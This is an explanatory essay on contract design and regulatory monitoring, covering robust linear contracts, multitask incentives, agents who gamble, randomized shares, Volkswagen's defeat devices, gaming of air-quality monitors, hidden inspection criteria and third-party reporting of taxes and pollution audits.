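Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely she thinks they are. Suppose the only possible surprise is the effortless alternative above, and the manager has it with probability p. The $40 bonus earns her 60 − 56p dollars on average and the half share earns her $50, so the bonus is better if p is below about 18 percent. Carroll's criterion leaves out such probabilities, so it suits a designer who can't estimate p, or who knows that an agent will search hard for whatever she missed.

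When only the agent's effort is hidden, a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the results, can earn less than the best contract of any kind. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the best linear contract earns 3 and the best contract overall earns 3.5. If the agent has n possible actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one, although a gap that large requires many actions whose costs and results differ enormously.

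The best contract requires exact knowledge of every cost and probability, and small errors can ruin it. It may even pay the agent less for a better result. Paying the agent a share of output is safer because the designer knows to err on the high side. If she sets the share a percentage point too high, she loses only about 1 percent of output.

Carroll's result doesn't depend much on some of his more extreme-looking assumptions. It is the same whether the designer fears that the agent has thousands of secret options or just one, provided that one could be of any kind. But if she could rule out everything except small variations on the known actions, a fixed share might no longer be best. The theorem also holds if she knows a minimum cost for each average level of output, so that the agent can't produce a lot for free. And she can't raise her guarantee by letting the agent choose from a menu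 of schemes.

The assumption that the agent never pays the designer matters much more. If the manager could pay the owner $75 a day in rent and keep all the takings, the owner would receive $75 whatever the manager did, and the manager would bear the loss from any trick that reduced the takings. Economists call this selling the firm to the agent, and it fails when the agent is too poor to pay the rent on a bad day.

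### Paying for a proxy

Lincoln Electric's pay per keystroke was already a linear contract. Carroll's guarantee did not protect the company because it wanted typed pages, not keystrokes.

The proof fails when pay is a share of a proxy, because the agent can then be paid without the designer making a profit. Suppose the shop owner pays the manager half of recorded sales, and he can "sell" $60 of goods a day to friends who return them the following month. He prefers this to working hard because it earns him $30 a day instead of a net $25, but the owner receives nothing in return for the $30. If he can record $600 of such sales, she loses $300. Her profit is not guaranteed unless something limits how far the proxy can rise without the real output.

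The manager might also benefit from an action in ways other than pay, such as by using the shop's van for his own deliveries. If such private benefits are worth at most $10 a day, Carroll's method still works, but the best share rises to about 59 percent and the guarantee falls to about $17. If they could be worth $75 or more, no scheme guarantees the owner anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable where the agent could steal all the output.

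Dütting and colleagues raise the choice between output and proxy in paying for AI. AI companies usually charge for their models by subscription or by the token, a small piece of text. Paying by the token resembles paying a writer by the keystroke. A brand that uses an AI agent to write advertisements could instead pay according to profit or audience engagement. The brand wants profit. Engagement is another proxy for it, since an advertisement can attract attention without selling anything.

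### When only one of two tasks can be measured

Even a proxy that the agent can't inflate may cover only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. Delays are common and very disruptive, and commercial construction contracts often include such rewards. Their explanation is that homeowners, unlike commercial buyers, mostly can't specify and check the quality of the work.

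In one model, a builder divides his time between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which she can't. An hour spent on either tires him equally. He is willing to work a certain number of hours without special incentive. Work done with no care is worthless to the homeowner.

Suppose a worker will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, and each day's work is worth $10 times the hours he spends on care times the hours he spends on speed. On a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he splits his time, so he spends four hours on each, as his employer asks, and the day's work is worth 10 × 4 × 4 = $160. If she adds a bonus of just $1 for each hour spent on speed, he earns more by moving all his time to speed. The day's work is then worth nothing, and she has to pay the bonus too. If she penalised speed instead, he would spend no time on it, and the work would again be worth nothing.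 The best bonus is zero, even if she can measure speed perfectly and he doesn't mind risk.

A $1 bonus has such a drastic effect only because the builder finds the two tasks completely interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for tasks that compete less directly. Let B₁ be the value of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and k the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best reward for an hour on the measured task is

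B₁ − kB₂.

A school might reward a teacher for preparing pupils for a test of basic skills. Suppose an extra hour on those skills is worth $30 and an hour on creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover, is worth $40. If each extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of creative work, worth $20, the school should pay $10 for it, a third of its value. If it displaces three quarters of an hour, the school should pay nothing. But if teaching basic skills makes creative work easier, so that each extra hour of preparation adds a quarter of an hour of creative work, the best reward is $40, more than the hour's own value. If the teacher dislikes risk and the test is a noisy measure, the $10 and $40 rewards should both be smaller.

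Weak incentives can therefore work better than strong ones, partly because agents respond eagerly to money. Test-based pay can also encourage cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

### Changing the job instead of the pay

A designer can also reduce k, the amount of unmeasured work that the reward displaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another. The company can then tie the first worker's pay closely to results and pay the second a fixed wage. If one teacher taught only basic skills and another only creative thinking, a bonus for test results would not tempt anyone to neglect creative work. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and a company can hardly separate a builder's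 work from the care it requires.

The designer can also restrict what else the agent may do. An employer can let a salesman on commission run personal errands during working hours, because he earns less when errands take time from selling. An official on a fixed salary loses no pay by running errands, so his employer has more reason to forbid them. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that constraints can replace rewards where performance is hard to assess.

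The designer can also let the agent own the asset he might neglect. High pay per delivery might lead an employee to wreck the company's van, but it will not lead a driver to wreck his own, because he would bear the loss.

Evidence from business fits these predictions fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of American electronics manufacturers, some of which employed their own salespeople while others used independent agents on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. Most of the factors the researchers tested from rival explanations, such as the need for specialised training, had no significant effect.

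McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The restaurants were very similar, so it is hard to attribute the difference in incentives to the work itself. But companies choose which restaurants to franchise, and the comparison doesn't show how a manager would have behaved with stronger incentives.

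*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) studies an agent with several tasks and a designer who sees a signal of his effort on each. She knows the average signals that each combination of efforts produces, but not how the signals vary around those averages. Zuo proves that the best guarantee again comes from a linear contract, which pays a fixed rate for each signal. This result can seem to favor rewarding every task.

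This is compatible with Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, because they assume that one task produces no signal at all, and because a linear contract may have very low rates, or a rate of zero for some tasks. Zuo's assumption about averages is the important one for loopholes, because a designer who knows the average signal for every possible effort has already ruled out the typist's trick, which produced thousands of keystrokes with almost no effort on typing. Zuo's theorem protects her from uncertainty about luck, but she needs Carroll's for protection from actions she did not know about.

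### Agents who gamble

Agents can exploit a pay scheme by taking risks, even if they can't fake their results. Suppose the shop manager is on the $40 bonus and can see by the afternoon that the day's takings will be $25. If he does nothing, he earns no bonus. If he stakes the takings on a fair double-or-nothing bet, they reach $50 half the time and his bonus averages $20. The owner would keep $25 without the bet but averages only $5 with it.

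*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent who works, sees how his output is turning out, and can then add any gamble that leaves average output unchanged. He will gamble wherever the pay scheme makes a possible gain worth more to him than an equal loss.

Gambling in effect turns the bonus into an 80 percent share of the first $50, since the manager can earn that much on average by betting. The owner would do just as well by offering that share openly, and she would avoid the risk. Barron and colleagues prove more generally that the designer loses nothing by choosing a scheme in which each extra dollar of output is worth no more to the agent than the last, which leaves the agent no reason to gamble.

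If the agent doesn't mind risk and his pay has a lower limit, the best scheme of this kind makes pay rise in a straight line with output. If the agent couldn't gamble, the designer would prefer to concentrate pay on very high output, which is the best sign of hard work. Because he can gamble, she can't make pay rise more and more steeply, and a straight line is the closest she can get to what she would prefer. If the agent dislikes risk, the best scheme may flatten out at high output. If gambling costs him something, pay can rise a little more steeply at the top than at the bottom.

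The same reasoning applies to salesmen who shift sales between periods. In a version of the model where the agent chooses when to record his output, a fixed rate per sale is again best, because he gains nothing by bunching sales.

This support for linear pay is largely independent of Carroll's, because Barron and colleagues assume the designer knows the probabilities and cares about her average result rather than the worst case. But they still assume she observes the final output accurately, so a manager who records fake sales would defeat their scheme too.

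### Drawing the share at random

Carroll left open whether a designer could raise her guarantee by drawing at random between different shares. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) showed that she can whenever the best fixed share is above zero.

Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, and a separate team found the best lottery, and the two groups later published it together as Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. Each share in the lottery is still a plain fraction of output. With one known action, the highest share in the draw is the value of s that maximises

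(se − c) ÷ (−ln(1 − s)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The maximum value of this expression is the new guarantee.

For the shop, the highest share is about 62 percent and the guarantee is about $38, compared with $25 for the best fixed share. The average share in the draw is about 36 percent, and the manager sees the result before he decides what to do. In about 30 percent of draws, his share is below 25 percent, too low to make hard work worthwhile.

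The lottery helps because an unknown action that does great damage under one share does less under others. When the manager always gets half, the most harmful unknown action is one that takes no effort and brings in just over $50 a day. With the lottery, the manager still prefers hard work whenever he draws a share much above one half, and when he draws a low share, the owner keeps most of the $50.

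| Owner's average profit | Hard work is the only productive option | He also has an effortless action worth just over $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed half share | $50 | About $25 |
| Best lottery | About $38 | About $38 |

The owner therefore gets a higher guarantee but earns less when the agent has no unforeseen options. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the ratio between the two guarantees can grow without limit as the cost of the known action approaches the value of its output, though both guarantees are then close to zero.

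The lottery raises the guarantee only if the agent's options don't depend on the draw. This is reasonable if they come from his skills or equipment, but much less so if he reads the scheme and then looks for a weakness in it. If the manager draws 50 percent and can then find the trick that does the most damage at 50 percent, the guarantee is again at most $25. This kind of randomness therefore helps least against the people most likely to look for loopholes.

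### When linear pay is no longer best

Nonlinear pay can also be better when the designer knows more about the agents. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati 2024) considers a designer who knows that her agents have the same options and can't affect one another's results.

Suppose two salespeople each bring in $100 if they succeed. Hard work always succeeds and costs each person $25. The owner could pay each person $50 for his own success, or pay each $50 only if both succeed. When both work hard, the two schemes cost the same. Suppose both then discover an effortless approach that works slightly more than half the time, which is just enough to tempt them under either scheme. Each now brings in about $50 on average. With individual pay, the owner pays each about $25 and keeps about $25 per person. With joint pay, both succeed only about a quarter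 of the time, so she pays each about $12.50 and keeps about $37.50 per person.

If the salespeople have many unknown options, each may slack a little more in response to the other's slacking, so the guarantee is lower than this example suggests. Kambhampati still proves that the best scheme for two such agents always makes each one's pay depend on the other's success and is not linear. This result assumes the agents can't interfere with each other. Kambhampati notes that the economists Dai and Toikka had earlier found that linear pay based on the team's total output is best when the designer can't rule out any kind of interaction between the agents.

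### Applying this to regulation

Regulators can rarely measure the results they want as easily as a shop owner can count her takings. A helmet law aims to prevent injuries that would otherwise have happened, and bank regulation aims to prevent crises that may be decades away. Most regulators have to rely on a proxy, so Carroll's guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

Where harm can be measured, charging a factory for all the harm it does works like renting a shop to its manager for a fixed rent. The factory bears the consequences of its choices, even if it uses a process the regulator has never heard of. The charge has the same weakness as the rent, because a bankrupt factory can't pay it.

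When a measure of harm is incomplete, as most are, the two-task model is more useful than Carroll's. Suppose removing a ton of air pollution is worth $100 but leaves 0.3 tons of toxic sludge, which does $200 of harm per ton and which the regulator can't track. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best charge on air pollution is $100 − 0.3 × $200 = $40 a ton. If the regulator ignored the sludge and charged the full $100, factories would remove too much air pollution and leave too much sludge in the ground. If she could measure the sludge as well, she should charge $100 a ton for air pollution and $200 a ton for sludge.

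The formula also gives one reason why many rules simply require or forbid something. A regulator who can't measure the sludge may be able to ban the cheapest way of dumping it, much as an employer who can't assess an official's work forbids him to run errands. Such a ban lowers k and lets her raise the charge on air pollution, but a factory can search the ban's wording for gaps too.

Random shares are harder to use in regulation. A regulator could set each factory's charge rate by lottery, but courts might object to treating identical factories differently. Factories also usually learn the rate long before they decide how to respond, so they have time to look for an exploit that suits it. Keeping the weights on different tasks secret until the work is done would deny them that time, but it would also leave honest factories unsure what to do.

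## Secret criteria and random checks

A factory that knows its charge rate in advance can look for a loophole that suits that rate, and one that knows when and how it will be inspected can comply only during the visit. Carmakers and local governments have both responded to known checks this way.

### Cars that passed only in the laboratory

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing test-sensing software in nearly half a million American diesel vehicles, according to Yacobucci (2015), a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service. The software fully turned on the emissions controls only during a test. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists some of the clues the software used to detect a test: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.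 These clues closely matched the conditions of the official test.

The Volkswagen cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The official test could not have revealed the excess. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered it by analysing emissions from cars in use in 2014, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

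American law bans such devices, so Volkswagen's conduct was evasion. European carmakers also improved their test results in ways the rules didn't expressly forbid. The European Union announced its first binding limit on new cars' carbon emissions in 2007 and began to enforce it in 2012. Several countries also started taxing cars by their official emissions. The official figure came from a laboratory test in which a driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Carmakers could remove side mirrors and optional equipment, tape over seams, over-inflate the tyres, or tune the engine to the accelerations in the test.

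Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured the effect with a Dutch fuel-card company's records of 24 million refuelling stops by 266,000 drivers, who entered their mileage at the pump. They calculated each car's real consumption by dividing the fuel bought by the distance driven since the last stop. Cars released around 1998 used about 12 percent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55 percent more. About 65 percent of the improvement in official ratings since the policies began did not occur on the road.

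These were company cars, and the employer usually paid for the fuel, so their drivers may have been less careful than others. That could distort the gap in any one year, but it would explain the increase only if drivers had become much more careless in newer cars. After Reynaert and Sallee controlled for factors such as model, distance driven and date, the gap still grew by at least 34 percentage points. It grew at every large carmaker they examined. The policy affected all carmakers at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and the evidence that the policy caused the increase is mostly the timing.

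Car buyers may even have benefited, because in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming the test saved carmakers money, and buyers gained more from the resulting lower prices than they lost from the misleading ratings. A regulator therefore can't count on customers to object, even though the missing emission cuts were worth about $1.2 billion a year.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

American counties have to keep the concentration of small particles in their air below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter rules and it may lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring sites take a sample only one day in six, on dates that the EPA publishes a year ahead.

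Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to estimate pollution on the other five days. In the areas around 1,193 of these sites, pollution from 2001 to 2013 was on average 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Sites that sampled every day had no such gap. When a site closed, its gap disappeared, although the official calendar continued. Weather doesn't follow a six-day calendar, so the pattern is hard to explain except as a response to monitoring.

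The gap exceeded 7 percent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Factories seldom know last month's readings, but local governments do, and they can urge residents to drive less. Zou found that local governments were 10 percent more likely to issue an air-quality warning on a monitored day. The increase accounted for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap, but it suggests that officials took part.

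A 7 percent difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days can decide whether a county passes. If pollution averages 14.5 micrograms per cubic meter on monitored days and 15.5 on the others, the monitors record 14.5, which is within the limit, but the true average is 15.3, which exceeds it.

One remedy is to measure more often. Even at sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $21,000 a year if it samples every sixth day and $41,000 if it samples daily, so six times as many samples cost only about twice as much. Frequent monitoring helps only while the monitors are running, though. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious ones in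 14 metropolitan areas.

### When to announce the checks

If a regulator can't check all the time, hiding the dates of its checks may not improve conduct. A known check at least produces good conduct while it lasts, but a hidden one may produce none. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the example of speeding to work out whether known or hidden checks work better.

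Suppose a road has ten equal stretches and the police can patrol two of them. A patrol catches everyone who speeds on its stretch, and the fine is $200. If drivers don't know where the patrols are, the expected fine is $40 a stretch. A driver who values speeding at $30 a stretch will slow down on all ten. If the police announce the two locations, he will slow down only on those two stretches.

Announcing the checks works better on a driver who values speeding at $150 a stretch. If they are secret, he speeds everywhere, because the expected fine is only $40 a stretch. If they are announced, he slows down where he would be certain to pay $200. Secrecy slows each driver it deters on all ten stretches, while the announcement slows every driver on two. If these are the only two kinds of driver, secrecy is better when more than a fifth are of the first kind.

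The police can also announce part of the plan, for example that both patrols will be somewhere within six named stretches.

| What the police announce | Expected fine per stretch where a patrol is possible | Slow stretches if speeding is worth $30 | If it is worth $60 | If it is worth $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about location | $40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Six stretches that contain both patrols | $67 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
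| The exact two stretches | $200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The more people gain by breaking a rule, the more narrowly the police have to concentrate a given number of patrols. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, apply similar reasoning to time and show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance instead of constant light surveillance.

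Lazear's main application is school tests. Students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test will cover, because otherwise they may decide that studying isn't worth the effort. Students who learn easily do better with a vaguer standard, because they will study the whole subject to be safe. If a class has both kinds of student, no single policy is best for everyone.

By the same reasoning, random monitoring dates might not make the air cleaner. A county would cut pollution every day if a one-in-six chance of being monitored were enough to make it act, but otherwise it might stop making the cuts it now makes on monitored days. Zou's evidence from closed sites suggests that these cuts are real reductions, not pollution moved to other days, so losing them would make the air slightly worse.

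Random dates would still make the measurements more accurate, because no county could prepare for them. If the county in the example stopped making its cuts, the monitors would record 15.5 micrograms, and the county would fail and face the stricter rules it had been avoiding.

### Hiding which task pays more

The police in Lazear's example have too few patrols to cover the road, but even a designer who can measure everything may want to hide how much each result will count. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which parts the examiners would test.

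Schools can game a ranking when its weights are public. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools responded to the U.S. News rankings, which based 25 percent of a school's score on selectivity and 20 percent on its graduates' success in finding jobs. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

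In Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model, the designer can measure only one task. Ederer and colleagues assume that she can measure both but doesn't know which one the agent finds easier.

Suppose a building needs cleaning and repairs. Half of caretakers find cleaning easier, half find repairs easier, and an hour of the harder task is 25 percent more tiring. If the owner pays $10 an hour for either task, a caretaker does only the one he finds easier. If she knew he found cleaning easier, she could pay $10 for cleaning and $12.50 for repairs, and he would be willing to do both.

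She doesn't know, so she might offer that contract alongside its mirror image and let him choose. But a caretaker who prefers cleaning will take the contract that pays $12.50 for cleaning, and only clean. Adding a fixed payment to the contract she wants him to choose doesn't help, because caretakers who prefer repairs find that contract even more attractive. Ederer and colleagues prove that no open menu of contracts with fixed rates for each task can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

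The owner could instead promise $20 an hour for one task and nothing for the other, and toss a coin after the work to decide which. A caretaker who only cleans then risks earning nothing, and he can protect himself by doing some of each. If b is the hourly rate for the winning task, λ is how tiring an hour of the harder task is compared with the easier one, and r measures his dislike of risk, the model gives

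hours on easier task − hours on harder task = ln(λ) ÷ (r × b),

as long as he does some of both.

Suppose r is 0.01, which means the caretaker would accept $88 for certain in place of an even chance of $50 or $150. The difference in hours between the two tasks is then ln(1.25) ÷ 0.2, or about 1.1. If his effort costs him, in dollars, half the square of his total hours, with each hour on the harder task counted as 1.25 hours, he spends about 4.6 hours on the easier task and 3.5 on the harder one. But a caretaker who would want $99 in place of the same gamble does only the easier task, so the coin toss only makes his pay random.

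Hiding the weights can beat every open menu of this kind if the designer cares enough about balance. It works best when:

- the agent only slightly prefers one task;
- he strongly dislikes risk; or
- errors in measuring the two tasks are small, or tend to go in the same direction.

Measurement errors matter because the coin toss makes pay depend mostly on one measure, so errors in the two measures can't offset each other.

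An open contract is better if the designer knows which task the agent prefers, or if the agent has no preference. It is also better if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to balance his work between the tasks, or if the designer's desire for balance is weaker than the agent's preference for the easier task.

This comparison leaves out more complicated open contracts. For each combination of hours, the owner could pay the caretaker a guaranteed amount that he values as much as the coin toss. He would work the same hours, and she would no longer have to compensate him for risk. In the example, this would save her only about 60 cents a day. Ederer and colleagues prefer the coin toss because such a formula would be hard to describe and understand.

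The dependence on risk aversion is a greater weakness when the agents are large companies. Lederman and Sichelman (2013), in *Enforcement as Substance in Tax Compliance*, note that big public companies should be nearly indifferent to risk because their shareholders can spread their money across many firms. Hidden weights would therefore do little to balance the efforts of some of the agents best able to pay for advice on loopholes.

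### Three different things to hide

A designer can keep a rule secret, so that people don't know what counts. She can also publish the rule but inspect at random times or vary the test. People then know what to do, but not when an inspector will come or what form the test will take. The caretaker's coin toss is closer to a varying test than to a secret rule, because he knows both pay formulas and the odds.

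| What the designer uses | After a leak | After many rounds | What agents can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rule | Fails until she changes the rule | Weakens as results reveal the rule | The criteria and their weights |
| Public rule, random inspection | Fails for the leaked dates | Holds if each draw is independent | The true odds of inspection |
| Public rule, varying test | Fails for the leaked versions | Holds if the versions differ enough | What all versions have in common |

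Secret rules are the least durable. If a ranking is a weighted sum of four published measures and the weights add up to 100 percent, anyone who knows the exact overall scores of three schools can usually calculate the weights. The publisher can change the weights every year, but then a school may rise or fall in the ranking even if it hasn't changed.

Random inspection stays effective longer than secret criteria, because the regulator can replace a leaked schedule by drawing a new one. The risk from leaks depends on how far ahead the regulator draws the dates. Zou notes that short notice is difficult because staff have to prepare filters and analyse samples, but that a random calendar drawn up at the start of the year might not stay secret from local polluters. If 20 people know the calendar and each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 33 percent, and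 a single leak would reveal all the year's dates.

Quotas can also make inspections predictable. If a regulator visits every factory exactly once a year, a factory visited in January is safe for the rest of the year. Giving each factory an independent one-in-twelve chance of a visit every month removes that safe period, but about 35 percent of factories will go a whole year without a visit. Random timing doesn't raise the average chance of detection. Drivers who use a road every day will learn roughly how often the police patrol it, and if the expected fine is too low, they will speed.

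A test that varies has to do so in ways the agent can't anticipate. Changing the order of speeds in the laboratory might not have been enough to get around Volkswagen's software, which could still have detected that nobody was turning the steering wheel. Testing cars on ordinary roads removes that clue. The emission limits stayed public after the scandal, but the EPA told all carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to find defeat devices, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported.

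Repetition causes a different problem for the coin toss. A caretaker who cleans for eight hours a day and does no repairs earns $160 or nothing each day. With a new toss every day, his pay over 250 days will usually be within about $2,500 of $20,000. If he budgets by the year, he may not mind that risk enough to do any repairs. A single toss for the whole year would give him a much stronger reason to do both tasks, but it would be a harsh way to pay anyone, since he would earn either $40,000 or nothing if he only cleaned.

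### Notice, equality and corruption

People can't obey a rule they have no way of knowing, so punishing them under a secret rule is unfair even if it deters exploits. The objection is weaker when the secret rule affects only a bonus. It hardly applies to random checks for compliance with a public rule, since drivers, for example, know the speed limit even when they don't know where the police are.

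Random inspection treats equal offenders unequally, since one speeder pays $200 and another pays nothing. But both faced the same odds, and either could have avoided the fine by slowing down. Hidden weights can be harder to defend, because two caretakers who did the same work may receive different pay. Varying tests raise a similar problem if one carmaker gets a harder route than another, so a regulator needs to adjust for difficulty.

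Officials can also sell secrets. If a day's warning of an inspection saves a factory $10,000, its owner could offer an official almost that much for the date. An official who chooses whom to inspect can also spare a friend and call the choice random. Drawing the names by lottery shortly before the visit leaves officials with less information to sell and less room for favours.

Lederman and Sichelman argue that a tax authority should publish a systematic enforcement policy instead of leaving each case to officials' discretion. They go further than most by suggesting it deliberately audit some groups less than others. Suppose the tax on an item is $10, and a seller who hides the sale pays $20 if an audit finds it. Hiding the sale costs $6 on average at a 30 percent audit rate and $12 at a 60 percent rate, so only the higher rate makes it cheaper to pay the tax. By auditing booksellers at the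 lower rate and petrol sellers at the higher one, the authority could in effect tax books less without changing the law. This would work even if sellers didn't mind risk.

Lederman and Sichelman accept that changing the law would often be better, and offer their scheme for cases where that isn't feasible. A serious drawback is that an honest bookseller still pays $10 and competes with rivals who pay $6 on average. The scheme also lets officials change the effect of a tax that the legislature chose.

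A regulator can publish its inspection policy without adopting that scheme. It can announce the rule, the odds of an inspection and the way it draws names, and keep only the next draw secret. Publishing low odds may embolden some people who had overestimated them, but it also lets outsiders check for favouritism. If every factory has a 10 percent chance of inspection each month, a particular factory has about a 0.2 percent chance of going five years without one. A journalist who learns that such a factory belongs to the mayor's brother has good reason to ask how the regulator drew the names.

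## Who reports, who checks and who pays the checker

Most rules depend on reports. Tax offices work from returns, lenders from accounts and environmental agencies from meter readings. Even if a lottery fairly decides which factory an inspector visits, the regulator still acts on what the inspector writes down. An agent who can slant the report may therefore not need a gap in the rule. How much the agent gains depends on which false reports he can make, and that depends largely on who writes the report and who pays them.

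### What people say and what they can prove

Economists usually start from the revelation principle. If a designer can get a result from self-interested agents under some set of rules, she can also get it by asking them for their private information and using the answers in a way that makes it in their interest to answer honestly.

Suppose two companies bid for a radio licence, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. All each knows about the other's valuation is that it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 million. If its rival bids half of what the licence is worth to it, a company does best to do the same, so one that values the licence at $8 million bids $4 million. The auctioneer could instead ask both companies for their true values and bid half on their behalf. If the company that values the licence at $8 million reported $6 million, the auctioneer would bid $3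 million for it. The company could have bid $3 million under the old rules, but $4 million was its best bid.

The auctioneer gains nothing from honesty here, because the winner still pays $4 million. The principle is useful mainly because it shortens the search for good rules. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) explained, when awarding that year's economics prize, that researchers can look for the best scheme among those in which people report their information directly, then translate it into something more realistic. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others extended it.

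The revelation principle assumes that anyone can make any claim, but a factory can't hand over a clean reading it never obtained. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) worked out when the principle still holds if the truth limits what people can claim.

*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) reproduces their example with three types of agent. Suppose the agents are factories whose emissions usually earn a grade of A, B or C. Readings vary, and each factory chooses which day's reading to submit. On a good day a B factory gets an A and a C factory gets a B, but a C factory never gets an A. The regulator wants to give only A and B factories a permit to run longer hours, which is worth $5,000 to any factory.

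| Usual grade | Readings the factory can submit | If a B is enough for the permit | If only an A is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Gets it | Gets it |
| B | B or A | Gets it | Gets it with its best reading |
| C | C or B | Gets it with its best reading | Does not get it |

Only the stricter rule gives the regulator the result she wants, and under that rule B factories overstate their usual grade. The revelation principle fails here because she can't get the same result from a rule under which every factory submits its usual grade. B factories would need to get the permit with a B, and C factories would then submit a B too.

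The revelation principle fails here because a C factory can pass for a B and a B factory can pass for an A, but a C factory can't pass for an A. Green and Laffont's nested range condition, under which the principle holds, rules out gaps like this. The condition holds for a farmer who must show his harvest to an official, because he can hide sacks but can't show sacks he doesn't have. If ten sacks can pass for eight, and eight for five, then ten can pass for five.

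Strausz shows that honest reporting works again if the designer separates the claim from the proof. The regulator first asks each factory for its usual grade, then tells it what evidence to produce. A factory that claims a B must submit one A reading, which a B factory can do but a C factory can't. Strausz compares this to asking for cash, because a man with $10 can say he has $20 but can't produce it.

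A designer may therefore have to demand stronger proof than her real standard requires, much as a legislature with an insincere rule sets a speed limit below the speed it wants. If she doesn't explain this, a scrupulous B factory that submits its ordinary reading loses the $5,000. Strausz's version avoids that problem because the regulator openly tells B factories to send their best reading.

### Reports from the other side

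A designer can also get the report from someone who doesn't gain by slanting it. Employers, for example, often report their employees' wages to the tax office.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied the difference this makes among a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The experiment assigned a random half to thorough audits and the rest to none. The following year, people chosen at random from both groups received letters threatening an audit.

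The Danish audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income. People who had been audited or sent a letter later declared more self-reported income, but neither audits nor letters changed third-party-reported income. Low evasion in Denmark therefore seems to be due more to a lack of opportunity than to unusual honesty.

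The experiment randomised audits and letters but not who reported the income, so people who want to cheat may have chosen work that lets them report their own earnings, which would explain part of the gap. But auditors probably miss some cash income that nobody else reported, so the true gap may be wider than the one they found.

Third-party reports do less to prevent the use of loopholes than to prevent evasion. Kleven and colleagues also found that higher marginal tax rates increased evasion on self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with legal avoidance and other changes in behavior. An employer's report makes it hard to hide a salary, but it doesn't stop an employee from using a tax scheme that follows the wording of the law.

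A third party's interests don't always oppose the taxpayer's, either. Wages reduce an employer's taxable profit, so it normally wants to report them. But suppose the employer pays tax at 25 percent and its employee at 40 percent. For every $100 of wages they keep off the books, the employee saves $40 and the employer loses a deduction worth $25, which leaves $15 for them to share. If both paid 25 percent, they would gain nothing. When the two can gain jointly, the tax office has to rely on the secret being hard to keep. A builder can easily pay his one assistant in cash, but a company with 500 employees would have to falsify its books, and any employee with a grievance could report it.

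### Auditors whom the polluters paid

A third party's report may be worthless if the agent chooses and pays the third party. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem after 1996, when its High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its water and air.

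As safeguards, the system limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose his certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

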